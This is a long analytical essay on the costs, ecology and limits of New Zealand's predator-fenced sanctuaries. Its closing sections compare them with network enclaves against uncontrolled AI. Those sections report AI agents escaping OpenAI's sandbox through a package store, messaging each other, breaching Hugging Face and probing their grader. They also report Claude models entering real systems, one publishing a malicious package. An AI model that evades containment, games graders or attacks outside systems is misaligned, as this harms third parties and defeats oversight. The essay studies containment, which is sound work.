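Maungatautari is 13 times the size of Karori but costs only about 50% more to run, even though prices rose in the 19 years between the two figures. A fenced sanctuary of any size seems to need over $1 million a year to pay for a manager, a few rangers, an ecologist, a visitor centre and insurance. This suggests that a small fenced sanctuary is expensive to run as well as to build, though three sites are too few to be sure and their budgets may not cover the same things.

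Even these sums would be higher without unpaid work. Brook Waimārama's roughly 300 volunteers recorded 25,151 hours in 2024/25, about the same as 12 to 14 full-time jobs, while the trust employed the equivalent of 9.8 full-time staff. At $25 an hour, the volunteers' time would cost about $630,000, more than the $604,000 the trust listed for salaries outside the campground. Volunteers spent almost 8,000 of those hours looking for pests, reading tracking cards, and inspecting and mending the fence.

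By comparison, the trust spent $38,224 on biosecurity and $13,007 on fence repairs, a total of $74 per hectare. These bills understate what it took to keep pests out. That year the fence had 11 breaches, and three sanctuary-wide surveys found mice each time and three rats in all, which staff and volunteers removed.

Orokonui, the fenced sanctuary near Dunedin, relies less heavily on volunteers. They gave more than 3,000 hours in the year described in the Otago Daily Times' *Nurturing success at Orokonui Ecosanctuary* (2026). Half of that time went to feeding birds, and about 500 hours went to fence checks, trap lines, tracks and bait stations. Orokonui trapped 288 predators outside its fence.

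### When the fence wears out

Zealandia's managers originally expected their fence, built in 1999, to last 25 years. It was still in use in 2025, though staff may have replaced parts of it. Brook Waimārama writes off about 3% of its fence's value a year, which implies a life of about 33 years. Maungatautari's chief executive, Helen Hughes, puts the average life at 30 years, according to Te Awamutu News' *Maunga sets $42m target*. Staff there replace sections as they break, and sometimes only the rivets, so the cost will be spread over time.

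Hughes expects replacing the whole fence to cost about $40 million. That was reported as double the original price, but Scofield and colleagues give the original price as $14 million. The two figures for the original price may not include the same costs. Brook Waimārama revalued its fence in 2024 and now lists it at $12.1 million before depreciation, compared with a planned cost of $3.2 million in the 2011 list.

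Both estimates are about $850,000 to $870,000 per kilometre, roughly three times the highest price in 2006. At that rate, new fences for Zealandia and Orokonui would cost over $7 million each.

Saving $40 million for a new fence at Maungatautari over 30 years would take $1.3 million a year, or about $400 per hectare. The trust's depreciation in 2023/24 was only about $300,000, according to Cambridge News' *Sanctuary numbers detailed* (2024). If the trust set aside only that much each year, it would save less than a quarter of what the fence will cost.

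Brook Waimārama's accounts are closer to the true figure because the trust revalued its assets. Its fence depreciates by about $363,000 a year, but it doesn't have the cash to set that aside. In 2024/25 it lost $1,190 before depreciation and $417,564 after it. According to the Charities Register, the trust spent more than it received in six of the ten years since 2016, but came out about $380,000 ahead over the decade. If the totals for all ten years leave out depreciation, as those for the last two do, that surplus would cover about one year of depreciation on the fence.

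Storms can force sanctuaries to spend money sooner than planned. In 2011, Scofield and colleagues asked what a cyclone would do to sanctuary budgets. On 26 May 2025, extreme rain at Brook Waimārama opened a hole under the fence, with a large slip below it, and jammed a culvert open, so staff had to start an incursion response. At the end of June the trust had $292,164 in the bank, but $259,120 of that was unspent grant money tied to particular purposes, which left about a week's spending. A public appeal raised more than $115,000 within days, and workers anchored the fence to bedrock with steel cables.

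### When the grants end

At first, DOC, the district council and the regional council each paid a third of Maungatautari's costs, but that arrangement did not last. *A predicament for Maungatautari* (Cambridge News, 2024) reports that by 2024 the trust had lost $1.5 million of funding over four years, including grants from DOC's Community Fund. Its income from funding and grants fell by 46% in one year, from $2.38 million to $1.29 million, and a profit of $155,312 became a loss of $547,976. That June, Hughes warned that the sanctuary might have to close by the end of August.

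The sanctuary stayed open, but the trust let seven of its 13 rangers go when $589,000 from Jobs for Nature, a government scheme that paid for conservation work, ran out. (The NZ Herald reports a drop from 14 to seven.) The remaining rangers stopped trapping predators outside the fence and concentrated on the fence. Storms stretched them to their limits because they had to clear fallen trees and branches quickly.

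A smaller team may take longer to reach a tree that has fallen on the fence. At the summer rate worked out earlier, taking six hours rather than three raises the chance that a pest gets through from 44% to 68%. There is no public evidence that more pests got into Maungatautari after the cuts, though a smaller team might miss any that did.

Closing the sanctuary for a year to save money would have been worse. At the rate of serious faults in Maungatautari's early records, the fence would probably have had a gap within a few months, and with nobody to mend it, pests would soon have got in. The trust would then have had to clear 3,363 ha again. Unlike a museum, which can close in a bad year and reopen later, a fenced sanctuary needs money every year to stay free of pests.

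In February 2025 the Government gave the trust $750,000 over three years, which the Waikato Herald reported as a one-off. At $5,000 a day, the grant covers 50 days a year. Waikato Regional Council says it granted $1.48 million over four years in June 2022, so that money was due to run out in 2026. The trust cut its loss to $34,000 in 2024/25, and Hughes told reporters it had done so "through sheer exhaustion".

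Grants have become hard to win. In its 2025 round, DOC's Community Fund received 291 applications for more than $141 million and funded about one in 15, giving $9.2 million to 20 groups. Brook Waimārama was one of them, with $351,232 over three years, mainly to protect the kākāriki karaka. A sanctuary that needs to win a grant every time will eventually miss out, as Maungatautari did.

Scofield and colleagues had warned in 2011 that a change of government or a cut in the conservation budget could disrupt everything, and they advised sanctuaries to plan for a shortfall. They also suspected that community grants were fuelling the boom in fences, because donors like to pay for something visible. That would explain why it seems easier to raise money for a new fence than for the rangers who look after it.

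### Campers, credits and endowments

Sanctuaries have looked for income other than grants, such as admission fees. At Brook Waimārama, 14,387 paying visitors brought in $133,197, only about a ninth of the sanctuary's own running costs.

The campground does much better. It earned $752,706 in its first full year, of which $400,000 was apparently a management fee from Nelson City Council. After the costs labelled as the campground's own, up to $260,000 was left for the sanctuary. Without that money, the trust would have made a heavy cash loss. So the council helps fund the sanctuary through both the fee and a yearly grant of about $200,000. The trust's auditor did not qualify the accounts but drew attention to how much the trust depends on outside income.

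Maungatautari's staff are considering new nature tours and a shuttle for walkers. The trust has also launched biodiversity credits on an international trading platform to let buyers pay towards conservation work. Hughes described the fund as "ticking along" but gave no figure.

Both trusts hope that an endowment will eventually make them secure. To pay out *C* dollars a year for ever, a fund that earns a rate of return *r* needs

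*E* = *C*/*r*

Maungatautari is aiming for a fund of $42 million, which Hughes expects to return $2 million a year, or about 4.8%. That is slightly more than the sanctuary's running costs of $1.8 million a year ($5,000 a day), but the trust intends the fund to pay for replacing the fence. If the running costs do not already include replacement, the two together come to about $3.2 million a year, which would require a fund of about $66 million.

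Inflation makes the sum larger still, because a fund that pays out everything it earns loses buying power each year. If prices rise by 2% a year and the trust reinvests enough to keep up, it can spend only about 2.8% of the fund each year. A $42 million fund would then provide about $1.2 million a year, a little less than the fence needs. To cover everything, the trust would need more than $110 million.

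Brook Waimārama Sanctuary set up a foundation in 2020 to hold gifts and bequests, with a goal of $10 million. The sanctuary's *JUNE 2026 Fan Tales* (2026) explains that the money stays separate from operating funds and that the income will help pay for annual operations. On the same assumptions, $10 million would provide about $280,000 a year, less than the yearly cost of wear on the fence.

The foundation had $410,000 in June 2025 and expected another $500,000 in bequests. According to the Charities Register, its income in 2023/24 was $12,537, enough to run the sanctuary for four days.

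## What the refuges have saved and what they cannot do

The kākāpō would almost certainly be extinct without islands cleared of predators. Its population was 51 in 1995 and 325 by 1 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *In 1995, New Zealand's flightless kākāpō population had fallen to 51 birds*, which draws on the Department of Conservation's records.

The first attempt to save kākāpō on an island failed. In 1894 the conservationist Richard Henry began moving hundreds of them to Resolution Island, but about six years later stoats reached the island and killed them. Between 1949 and 1973, people searched for kākāpō 60 times and caught six, all male. In 1977 searchers found another population on Stewart Island, where cats were killing the birds. Over the next two decades, conservationists moved the survivors to Codfish Island (Whenua Hou), Maud Island and Little Barrier Island.

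Moving the kākāpō was not enough, because rats were still killing chicks. At least 12 had hatched by 1995, and only three survived. DOC cleared rats from Codfish in 1998 and from Little Barrier in 2004. It had already removed the weka from Codfish, although managers elsewhere work to protect weka.

The kākāpō population grew from 51 birds to 325 in 31 years, or about 6% a year. Rangers also feed the birds, watch their nests and hatch some of the eggs in incubators. DOC changed its whole approach after 1995, so these figures can't be used to separate the effect of removing rats from that of the extra care.

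In a 2008 assessment cited by Innes and colleagues, Miskelly and colleagues found that 19 kinds of bird had become less threatened since 2005. They attributed this to eradications on islands and to moving birds to places with few or no predators.

### What lives inside the fences

In the ten years or so to 2012, managers moved native animals to 24 fenced sites in 63 releases covering 40 species, and to pest-free offshore islands in 82 releases. Some of these species, including the tuatara, the little spotted kiwi, the hihi and Hamilton's frog, had been missing from the main islands for a century. Some releases fail, so these counts measure effort rather than success.

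Counts of animals and plants are better evidence of what happened afterwards.

| Sanctuary | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maungatautari | Tūī and bellbirds heard or seen in five minutes | About double, compared with sites without the same pest control |
| Maungatautari | Adult tree wētā | 12 times as many after the eradication |
| Maungatautari | Other wētā | 52 times as many after the eradication |
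| Zealandia | Tree seedlings | Much denser, with more of the species that possums eat |
| Orokonui | Fruit-eating native birds, and saplings of the trees whose seeds they spread | More in and near the sanctuary than 20 km away |
| Tāwharanui | Bellbird, kākā and three seabirds | All five arrived unaided |

The figures for wētā may overstate the gain. Researchers counted them with pitfall traps and tracking tunnels, which record only insects that walk into them, and wētā may walk about more when there are no rats. The count also dates from 2011, before managers stopped controlling mice on the main part of the mountain. Wētā did worse where mice were plentiful, so the gain may have shrunk since then.

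### Eradication compared with suppression

Suppression can cover far more land than eradication, so managers need to know which species can live with a few predators. Ecologists work this out with a density-impact function, a curve that plots how well a native species does against the number of pests around it. For the kōkako, they plotted the share of nests that produced young against the numbers of possums and ship rats. Killing the last few rats gains little if the curve is flat near zero, but only eradication will help if it falls steeply as soon as any rats are present.

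Innes, Binny and colleagues (2017) report in *Sanctuaries, & biodiversity responses to pest control* that researchers have worked out few of these curves. Using what was known, they matched kākā, kiwi, kōkako, robins, the whio (blue duck) and tree wētā with unfenced sites where managers trap and poison intensively. They matched hihi, tīeke, takahē (a large flightless rail), kākāpō, tuatara and giant wētā with fenced sanctuaries and islands.

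One study compared land under pest control with land without it, using 782,322 monitoring records of 438 species from 21 sites, made between 1995 and 2016. Some species increased and others declined. The study concluded that competition and habitat matter as well as pests, and recommended at least ten years of monitoring by standard methods.

Only four of the 21 sites had fences, so the comparison includes little evidence about fenced sites. The method may also understate the benefit of eradication. The birds that benefit most, such as the tīeke, do not live on unmanaged land, so there is no outside population to compare them with.

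### Are fenced sanctuaries expensive zoos?

In 2011, Scofield and colleagues compared fenced sanctuaries to expensive zoos for biological as well as financial reasons. They judged the sanctuaries by whether the species released there had since moved to a safer threat category. They found no published evidence that fences made native birds breed better or live longer, and they argued that a population is not self-sustaining if it depends on a fence that people must maintain forever.

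Innes and colleagues rightly replied that threat categories were an unfair test. A category applies to a whole species, and assessors look at changes over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. Every fenced sanctuary larger than 60 ha, except Zealandia, dated from 2004 or later. Innes and colleagues also noted that four of the 19 birds whose status had improved, the brown teal, the little spotted kiwi and both kinds of saddleback, lived both in fenced sanctuaries and elsewhere. This is only weak evidence for fences, because the island populations may account for the improvement.

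Scofield and colleagues were right that populations in fenced sanctuaries depend on people, but so do island populations. They took their definition of "self-sustaining" from a British list of wild birds, and hardly any population on a New Zealand island would meet it either, because people have to keep watching for rats.

Later evidence has mostly favoured the sanctuaries. Tīeke, hihi and tuatara are back on the main islands, and the 2019 review of ecosanctuaries, which Predator Free NZ summarises, credits ring fences with their return. Innes led both that review and the 2012 reply, so the review is not an independent verdict.

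The comparison with zoos partly fits small sites and species that need constant care. In 2012, 79% of fenced sanctuaries covered less than 240 ha. At Orokonui, volunteers spend half their hours feeding birds. The kākāpō islands, with their feeding stations and incubators, are more like zoos than Maungatautari is. But unlike zoo animals, animals in refuges can change the forest around them and settle in nearby suburbs.

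### Birds that leave

Birds spread from the sanctuaries. Within 10 km of Maungatautari, the number of tūī in private gardens more than doubled after the eradication. Whiteheads and tomtits released at Zealandia moved into the country around Wellington. Kākā, bellbirds and red-crowned kākāriki have also returned to the city's forests, probably in part from Zealandia, though pest control elsewhere in the region will have helped.

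Tūī, bellbirds and kererū (the native pigeon) can cross 20 km or more of pasture or water, but tīeke will cross no more than about 250 m of pasture, and kōkako about 100 m. Predator Free NZ's *What's outside the fence matters too* reports that Olivia Burge and colleagues used these distances in 2021 to study the land around 15 fenced and three unfenced sanctuaries. They found little good habitat around many of the fenced sites, and fenced peninsulas were the worst off on average. A peninsula is cheap to fence because the sea protects most of its edge, but the sea also cuts its birds off from other forest.

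Nearby forest may draw birds away from a safer site. Managers released toutouwai, the North Island robin, at one suitable site, but birds moved to private land where more females and chicks died. The population at the release site eventually died out.

A simple calculation gives the point at which this happens. Suppose that a share *s* of adults survives each year, that each adult adds *b* young birds on average, and that a share *e* of the young leaves and dies outside. A population of *N* birds then becomes

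*N*′ = *N* × (*s* + *b*(1 − *e*))

A refuge's population holds steady or grows only if *e*, the share of young it loses, is no more than 1 − (1 − *s*)/*b*, where *s* is the share of adults that survive each year and *b* is the number of young each adult adds. If 80% of adults survive and each adds 0.3 young, the refuge can lose up to a third of its young without shrinking. If it loses half, the population shrinks by 5% a year even if no predator gets through the fence.

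Burge and colleagues note that most rare birds have increased after managers fenced a site, so such losses are probably not typical. They still advise caution about linking safe habitat to unsafe habitat while predators remain outside.

### Small populations and missing habitats

Birds that stay inside a refuge can lose genetic variation. Parks, Clifton and colleagues (2012), in *Now that we have our pest-proof fence, are we safe or trapped?*, point out that a fence can isolate animals in a way that would not happen in nature. Isolated populations lose variation by chance. In standard theory, a population with *N* breeding animals keeps a share (1 − 1/(2*N*))^*t* of its variation after *t* generations. With 50 breeding birds, it keeps 82% after 20 generations, and with 500 it keeps 98%. Managers can slow the loss by moving a few birds between refuges, but they have to keep doing it indefinitely.

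Most of New Zealand's types of land environment are missing from its offshore islands or occur there only in small patches, so a species that needs one of these has to survive on the main islands or in captivity. Fenced sanctuaries have filled this gap unevenly because local groups choose the sites, mostly near towns, where little forest is left. Burge and colleagues would put more sanctuaries in the large forests on the south and west coasts of the South Island, and think this needs national planning.

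### Bird flu flies over the fence

Pest fences cannot keep out H5N1 bird flu, which reached New Zealand in July 2026. On 15 July officials confirmed it in a brown skua, an ocean-going seabird, found on Petone beach in Wellington (New Zealand Government's *H5 bird flu confirmed in New Zealand* (2026)). Two days later they confirmed it in a kāhu, the native swamp harrier, in the Wairarapa. Harriers catch the virus by eating infected birds, and this one may have done so on the coast (New Zealand Government's *Bird flu work steps up* (2026)).

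New Zealand's chief veterinary officer, Mary van Andel, expected H5 bird flu to become endemic within months, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand confirms 2nd case of H5 bird flu in native bird* (2026). That had not visibly happened by spring. There were still only three confirmed cases in September, and in November the Department of Conservation's *What to do if you see three or more sick or dead birds* reported no evidence of mass deaths.

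Distance makes it hard for rats to return to a cleared island such as Campbell, but it does little to stop a virus that seabirds carry. In October, Australia confirmed H5N1 in an elephant seal and a gull on Macquarie Island, one of the largest islands ever cleared of rats. On Australia's remote Heard Island, the virus had killed more than 13,000 baby seals, according to local media cited in Reuters' *Australia confirms first H5N1 bird flu case on sub-Antarctic Macquarie Island*. Clearing an island of rats may even raise the risk of infection a little, because it lets more seabirds nest there.

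DOC responded by protecting birds rather than places. In early July, when H5 bird flu had reached Australia but not yet New Zealand, it began vaccinating about 300 breeding birds of five species: kākāpō, takahē, shore plover, kakī (the black stilt) and kākāriki karaka. All were in captivity or, for kākāpō and takahē, on offshore islands (Department of Conservation, *DOC to vaccinate 'at risk' birds against bird flu*, 2026). By 16 July, 67 birds had received a first dose (Department of Conservation, *DOC on alert after H5 bird flu detection*, 2026).

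The plan is to vaccinate 90 kākāpō, a little over a quarter of the population, against bird flu. The work centres on Codfish Island, where kākāpō live among petrels and other seabirds that can carry the virus (Otago Daily Times, *Ninety kākāpō to be vaccinated against bird flu*, 2026). Those seabirds were away for the winter, so the vets had some time before they returned.

The birds' antibodies fade over the year after vaccination. In a trial, every kākāpō had raised antibodies at three months, 78% did at six months and 25% at twelve. For takahē the share was 100% at six months and zero at twelve. The Department of Conservation (DOC)'s *H5 avian influenza vaccine trial report* recommends a booster after nine to twelve months where possible. If the 90 kākāpō respond as the trial birds did, about 70 will have raised antibodies after six months and about 22 after a year. Nobody knows how well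 antibodies protect these birds, because DOC would not deliberately infect a threatened species to find out.

Vets can vaccinate only a few birds against bird flu, because the birds must be caught repeatedly. According to the Department of Conservation (DOC), a panel reviewed all 80 threatened bird species for infection risk, the harm an outbreak could do, and whether vaccination was practical. Wildlife advocates in Kaikōura asked DOC to add their declining little penguins to the vaccine list, since the birds are used to being handled. DOC refused because the species as a whole is not at risk of extinction, and catching the birds is slow and stresses them. The Otago Daily Times article *Little penguins left off bird flu vaccine list* also reports that the regional council had just helped to pay for a predator fence around one of the penguins' main nesting colonies. The fence should keep stoats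 out, but gulls can still land among the nests.

### Clearing the land outside

If no refuge is certain to keep predators out, people could try to eradicate the predators outside. Predator Free 2050 aims to do this, and the Russell Peninsula in Northland is one of the places closest to achieving it. By November 2026, a community project there had cleared rats from about 1,000 ha and possums from 2,000 ha, according to the Department of Conservation's *Landowner support key to Predator Free Russell success* (2026). At Tapeka, at the tip of the peninsula, trappers had caught no rats for six months.

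The project has 7,500 traps and 10,500 bait stations, or six devices per hectare if they cover the 3,000 ha that it hopes to free of possums by 2031. It costs about $500,000 a year, or less than $200 per hectare. Waiheke, where stoats are the main target, has one trap for every six hectares.

Rats still arrive by boat or swim across from nearby land. In DOC's terms this is elimination rather than eradication, and it lasts only as long as somebody catches the newcomers. The team has begun removing traps from places with nothing left to catch, which saves work but means that traps will no longer be in place there before a rat lands.

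The project also needs permission from about 1,000 landowners, who can each withdraw it at any time. About 98% have agreed, which leaves some 20 who have not. A ship rat can live on little more than a hectare, so one refusal could leave rats a place to breed.

The estimated number of kiwi at Russell rose from a few hundred in 2016 to about 2,200 by 2025, and DOC puts the growth at close to 10% a year. Those figures do not quite agree, because at 10% a year the population would have grown only 2.4-fold, from more than 900 kiwi in 2016. The first estimate was probably too low, or numbers rose faster at the start. Volunteers had protected kiwi for years before the push to remove every rat began in 2022, so the increase is mainly evidence for suppressing predators rather than eradicating them.

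In South Westland, DOC, the company Zero Invasive Predators and local people are trying to clear a much larger area, which would be the biggest predator-free sanctuary on the main islands. DOC's principal scientist for predators, Elaine Murphy, says reinvasion remains a problem and the team is learning to manage it more cheaply (frainger (2026), in *New stoat bait a 30-year journey for predator-free scientist*). The sanctuary's size should help, since a larger area has less boundary per hectare. Wellington's project works among houses, where teams need a dense network of chew cards to be sure the rats are gone.

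Murphy's team has also tested a meat sausage bait for stoats that contains the poison PAPP. After aircraft dropped one bait per hectare over part of Fiordland, the team detected no stoats. A stoat's home range can exceed 100 ha, so each animal may have had a hundred baits to find, whereas rats need thousands of pellets per hectare. Some stoats may have survived undetected, because they often avoid cameras and traps. Regulators still have to approve the bait, which Murphy hopes will be in wide use within two or three years.

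She plans to test a stronger version on feral cats, which the Government added to the Predator Free 2050 list in March 2026. The new target does not cover pet cats. At Russell, a camera filmed a roaming cat, possibly a pet, inspecting a kiwi burrow days after the chick had left.

Short-term grants fund this work, much as they do the fenced sanctuaries. The wider Bay of Islands project, which includes Russell, has $1.8 million from the regional council and $1.2 million over three years from Foundation North, a community funder. DOC is giving $475,000 for 18 months, about a seventh of the total.

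Even if the national eradication programme succeeded completely, some species would still need fenced sanctuaries. The programme does not cover mice or hedgehogs, whereas ring-fenced sanctuaries target nearly 14 pest species on average. Insects and lizards that mice eat would still need defended sites, and so might birds that nest on riverbeds. Many birds would also lack habitat. Burge and colleagues found no high-quality habitat in the land they examined around Riccarton Bush and Young Nicks Head, even assuming the predators were gone. By 2002, forest covered less than 30% of the land in 55 of New Zealand's 73 districts, and below that level many forest species die out locally.

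## What an enclave free of uncontrolled AI would be, and how AI could get in

Nobody is known to have built an enclave against uncontrolled AI. The closest evidence is official advice on running power grids and water plants while they are cut off from other networks, a record of malware that reached isolated networks, and two sets of break-ins by AI agents that came to light in July 2026. The attackers were either people or AI systems that their developers could still switch off. Applying this evidence to AI that nobody can stop is inference, and so is matching each kind of enclave to a kind of predator-free refuge.

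A rat has to be inside a refuge to do harm there, but an AI system can run on computers in another country and act on a network through whatever connection it has found. An enclave therefore has to keep copies of the system off its own machines and also prevent remote control. Cutting the connection ends remote control at once, but it does not remove a copy that is already inside or a simpler program that the system left behind.

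### Kinds of enclave

| Kind of enclave | Nearest refuge | What still crosses the boundary | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with no outside connection | Offshore island | People, equipment, storage devices | One cable or wireless card can end the isolation |
| Filtered network | Ring fence | Data that the filter lets through | A filter has to judge what is in a file, while a mesh only has to be fine enough |
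| Region without advanced computing | Fenced peninsula | People, goods, ordinary phone and internet traffic | AI could not run there but could still act there |

Official advice for operators of essential services deals with similar issues. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published a guide to isolating the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. CISA (2026), the United States agency for infrastructure security, co-published it in collaboration with the FBI and other partners.

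The agencies consider physical isolation the most effective protection. A vital network should share no switches, routers or computers with any other network, and nobody outside should be able to control even its backup generators. Unlike Campbell Island, which will always be 600 km from the mainland, a network can lose its isolation whenever someone plugs something in, so staff have to keep checking that no link to the outside has reappeared.

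For services that need outside data, the agencies suggest data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, or other specialised filters between networks. This is like a ring fence with gates. But the 6 mm mesh of a pest fence works because a mouse cannot make itself smaller, whereas the writer of a malicious file may know what the filter looks for and disguise the file to get through.

A region without advanced computing would be a country or district with no machines able to run a large AI model. It would resemble Motutapere, an island that may be too small to sustain the stoats that swim to it. People in the region would still make phone calls, trade and use the internet, so a system running elsewhere could reach them, much as rats reach Tāwharanui along the beach. The definition of "advanced" would need revising if smaller machines became able to run capable models.

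Utilities spread over a wide area pose a similar problem, because they often have to use a telephone company's lines. The agencies advise treating every such line as "untrusted and potentially hostile" and encrypting everything sent over it. Encryption protects the messages, but the utility still depends on the telephone company to carry them.

### How long a network can stay cut off

The July guide builds on the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), which asks operators to be able to cut vital systems off from all other networks for three months while still providing essential services, and to be able to rebuild those systems completely. The agency warns that isolation will break business processes, that staff will probably have to do automated work by hand, and that operators may struggle at first to isolate their systems completely.

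CISA announced its own version in May 2026. It is not binding, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). The advice is mainly about criminals and hackers working for states, but the Australian agency's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* names advanced AI among the technologies making attackers more capable.

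Three months of isolation is a long time for a power company, but an enclave would have to stay closed for as long as uncontrolled AI was at large. Isolation gets harder to maintain with time. The agencies warn that isolated systems miss security updates and that outside experts see less of what is happening in them. The machines that check storage devices for malware may not receive updates either. An enclave would therefore need its own people to examine and install updates for years, and money to pay them, just as Maungatautari needs rangers every year.

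The enclave would also have to be free of uncontrolled AI when it closed, or it would be like a forest fenced with mice still inside. When American planners prepare to isolate a network, they assume that attackers may already be in it. The Australian advice asks operators to keep tested backups offline so that they can rebuild from a copy they trust.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a closed test environment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An agent here is an AI model that works through a task by itself using tools, such as a computer to run commands on. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, so it had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have. It published a technical report on the incident in August.

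The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could fetch software packages from a store inside OpenAI's network, and the store could reach the internet. Agents began leaving each other messages in the store on 12 May and were using it to get online by 26 May. Staff took the store offline in early July, after agents had taken control of it and their activity had made it crash. Staff also closed the routes they knew of, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day agents got out through a flaw that nobody had known about.

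Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eleven days after the agents got back online, and staff connected it to the breach on 20 July.

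An internal OpenAI team had already seen some of the activity in late May, and on 27 June staff responding to an alert advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on these warnings. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that some of the early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

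OpenAI also let in investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and were looking for ways to trick the program that marked their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

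Wijk and colleagues covered only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where the findings appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that the investigation was not truly independent. They also pointed out that the investigators had no access to the main model and had to rely on AI to read the transcripts, including a model that had taken part. These objections are reasonable, but they mostly concern why the agents acted as they did. Both companies have said that the agents got out and broke in, so that is not in dispute.

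Hugging Face is a public platform that accepts uploads from strangers, so we can learn little from its breach about an isolated network. The failure of OpenAI's test environment is more relevant. That environment was meant to keep an AI in rather than out, but it was also a filtered network with one permitted service, and the AI got out through that service. If an enclave were built the same way, an AI could get in through the permitted service.

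The agents were not fully uncontrolled, since OpenAI was able to shut them down. OpenAI also found that the instructions and tools its models are given in public use can cut their tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. This is of little help to an enclave, because an AI system that nobody controls might not have those safeguards.

### An open gate at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude got into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Claude did not have to break through any barrier to reach the internet. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment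 had left the machines online. Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise and got in by basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords.

As evidence mounted that the targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the internet, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer test model stopped. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

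Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect several. Pest fences similarly fail more often because of an open gate or a fallen tree than because an animal gets past intact mesh.

### Routes into an enclave

An enclave's staff would have to find all its outside connections before they could close them. The Australian guide lists the links that operators should look for, including suppliers' remote access, cloud services, other utilities, radio, satellite and Wi-Fi. Staff would also have to look for indirect links, because a network without direct internet access may still be reachable through another computer. ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) describes a campaign in which intruders stayed for up to ten years in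 organisations' networks, some of which had no direct internet access. The intruders reportedly got in through machines that faced the internet and moved inwards from there.

An enclave would find it harder to do without software updates than without connections. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before the registry's security systems removed it about an hour later. One of the 15 belonged to a security company whose scanner installed the package to check it. An enclave that waited a week before installing anything new would have avoided this package.

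But waiting to install updates leaves known flaws open. On 19 July agents inside OpenAI's network used a recently published operating system flaw to get deeper into the network. The enclave would have to choose between installing updates before anyone has had time to check them and running software with publicly known flaws. Refuges have an easier version of this problem, since staff can hold a crate of stores in a sealed room for as long as they like without making the island more vulnerable.

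New hardware could bring in an infection because it arrives with software already on it, much as the equipment for Mangere Island arrived with a mouse and her nest. None of the infections described here came in that way, so this danger is inferred. Operators can reduce it by storing spare parts before they need them. The Australian agency advises this too, but to speed up rebuilding. The choice of hardware also affects what could run in the enclave. Ordinary office computers could not run a copy of a large model, but they could run a small program that one had written.

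Removable media, such as USB drives, have the longest record as a way into isolated networks. The security company ESET studied 17 sets of spying tools built over 15 years to get into such networks, and all 17 used USB drives, SecurityWeek reports. No publicly disclosed attack was known to have used the more exotic techniques that had attracted a lot of attention, according to ESET's site, WeLiveSecurity (2021).

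The count is less conclusive than it looks because ESET included only tools that set up a hidden offline channel between the network and the attacker, and a drive that staff carry back and forth is the obvious way to do that. The count also leaves out tools that nobody has found. Later cases still fit the pattern. According to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*, a group called GoldenJackal used USB drives to steal information from isolated European government systems at least three times. VPNCentral's *North Korean APT37 Ruby Jumper Campaign Targets Air-Gapped Systems* describes a similar campaign that the security company Zscaler uncovered.

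Someone had to carry each of those drives, usually without knowing what was on it. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas says that isolation "is not a silver bullet" because attackers can still exploit outdated systems and poor habits. Boat inspections in the Hauraki Gulf also depend on habits, and at Rangitoto a good rate of checking would still let in about 30,000 unchecked visitors a year. An enclave could do much better because its staff would be known and could be searched. It could also ban outside storage devices and use only its own.

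Some people would let AI in on purpose. There has been no enclave yet, so no case is on record, but New Zealand's settlers released stoats because they expected to benefit. People in an enclave who had to do by hand what their competitors outside did with AI would have a strong reason to make an exception for one useful system.

The enclave might permit this. Its purpose is to exclude AI that nobody controls, and it could allow AI that its members do control, much as the target for feral cats leaves out pet cats. That rule would be hard to enforce, because a system may go from controlled to uncontrolled without crossing any boundary. OpenAI's agents, for example, started out as its own test subjects inside its own network. An enclave that used capable AI could lose control of it inside the enclave, and a fence would not prevent that.

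### Attackers that learn

Unlike a rat, an AI system could understand what a boundary is for, study it, deceive the people who maintain it and share what it learns. The record of keeping out rats may therefore make us far too optimistic about keeping out AI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who looked into the July attack doubt that better security controls alone will prevent a repeat as agents become more capable.

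Animals in the fence trials also learned, but most of what a rat learns is lost when it dies. The designers only had to build a fence that exceeded each species' physical limits. Those limits don't change, so a sound fence that stops mice now will still stop them in 30 years. OpenAI had tested and validated its closed environment before the agents escaped. Even if a network contains this year's models, next year's may be able to get through it.

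Sharing changes the arithmetic. Suppose that each of 1,000 animals has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way in. The chance that at least one succeeds is

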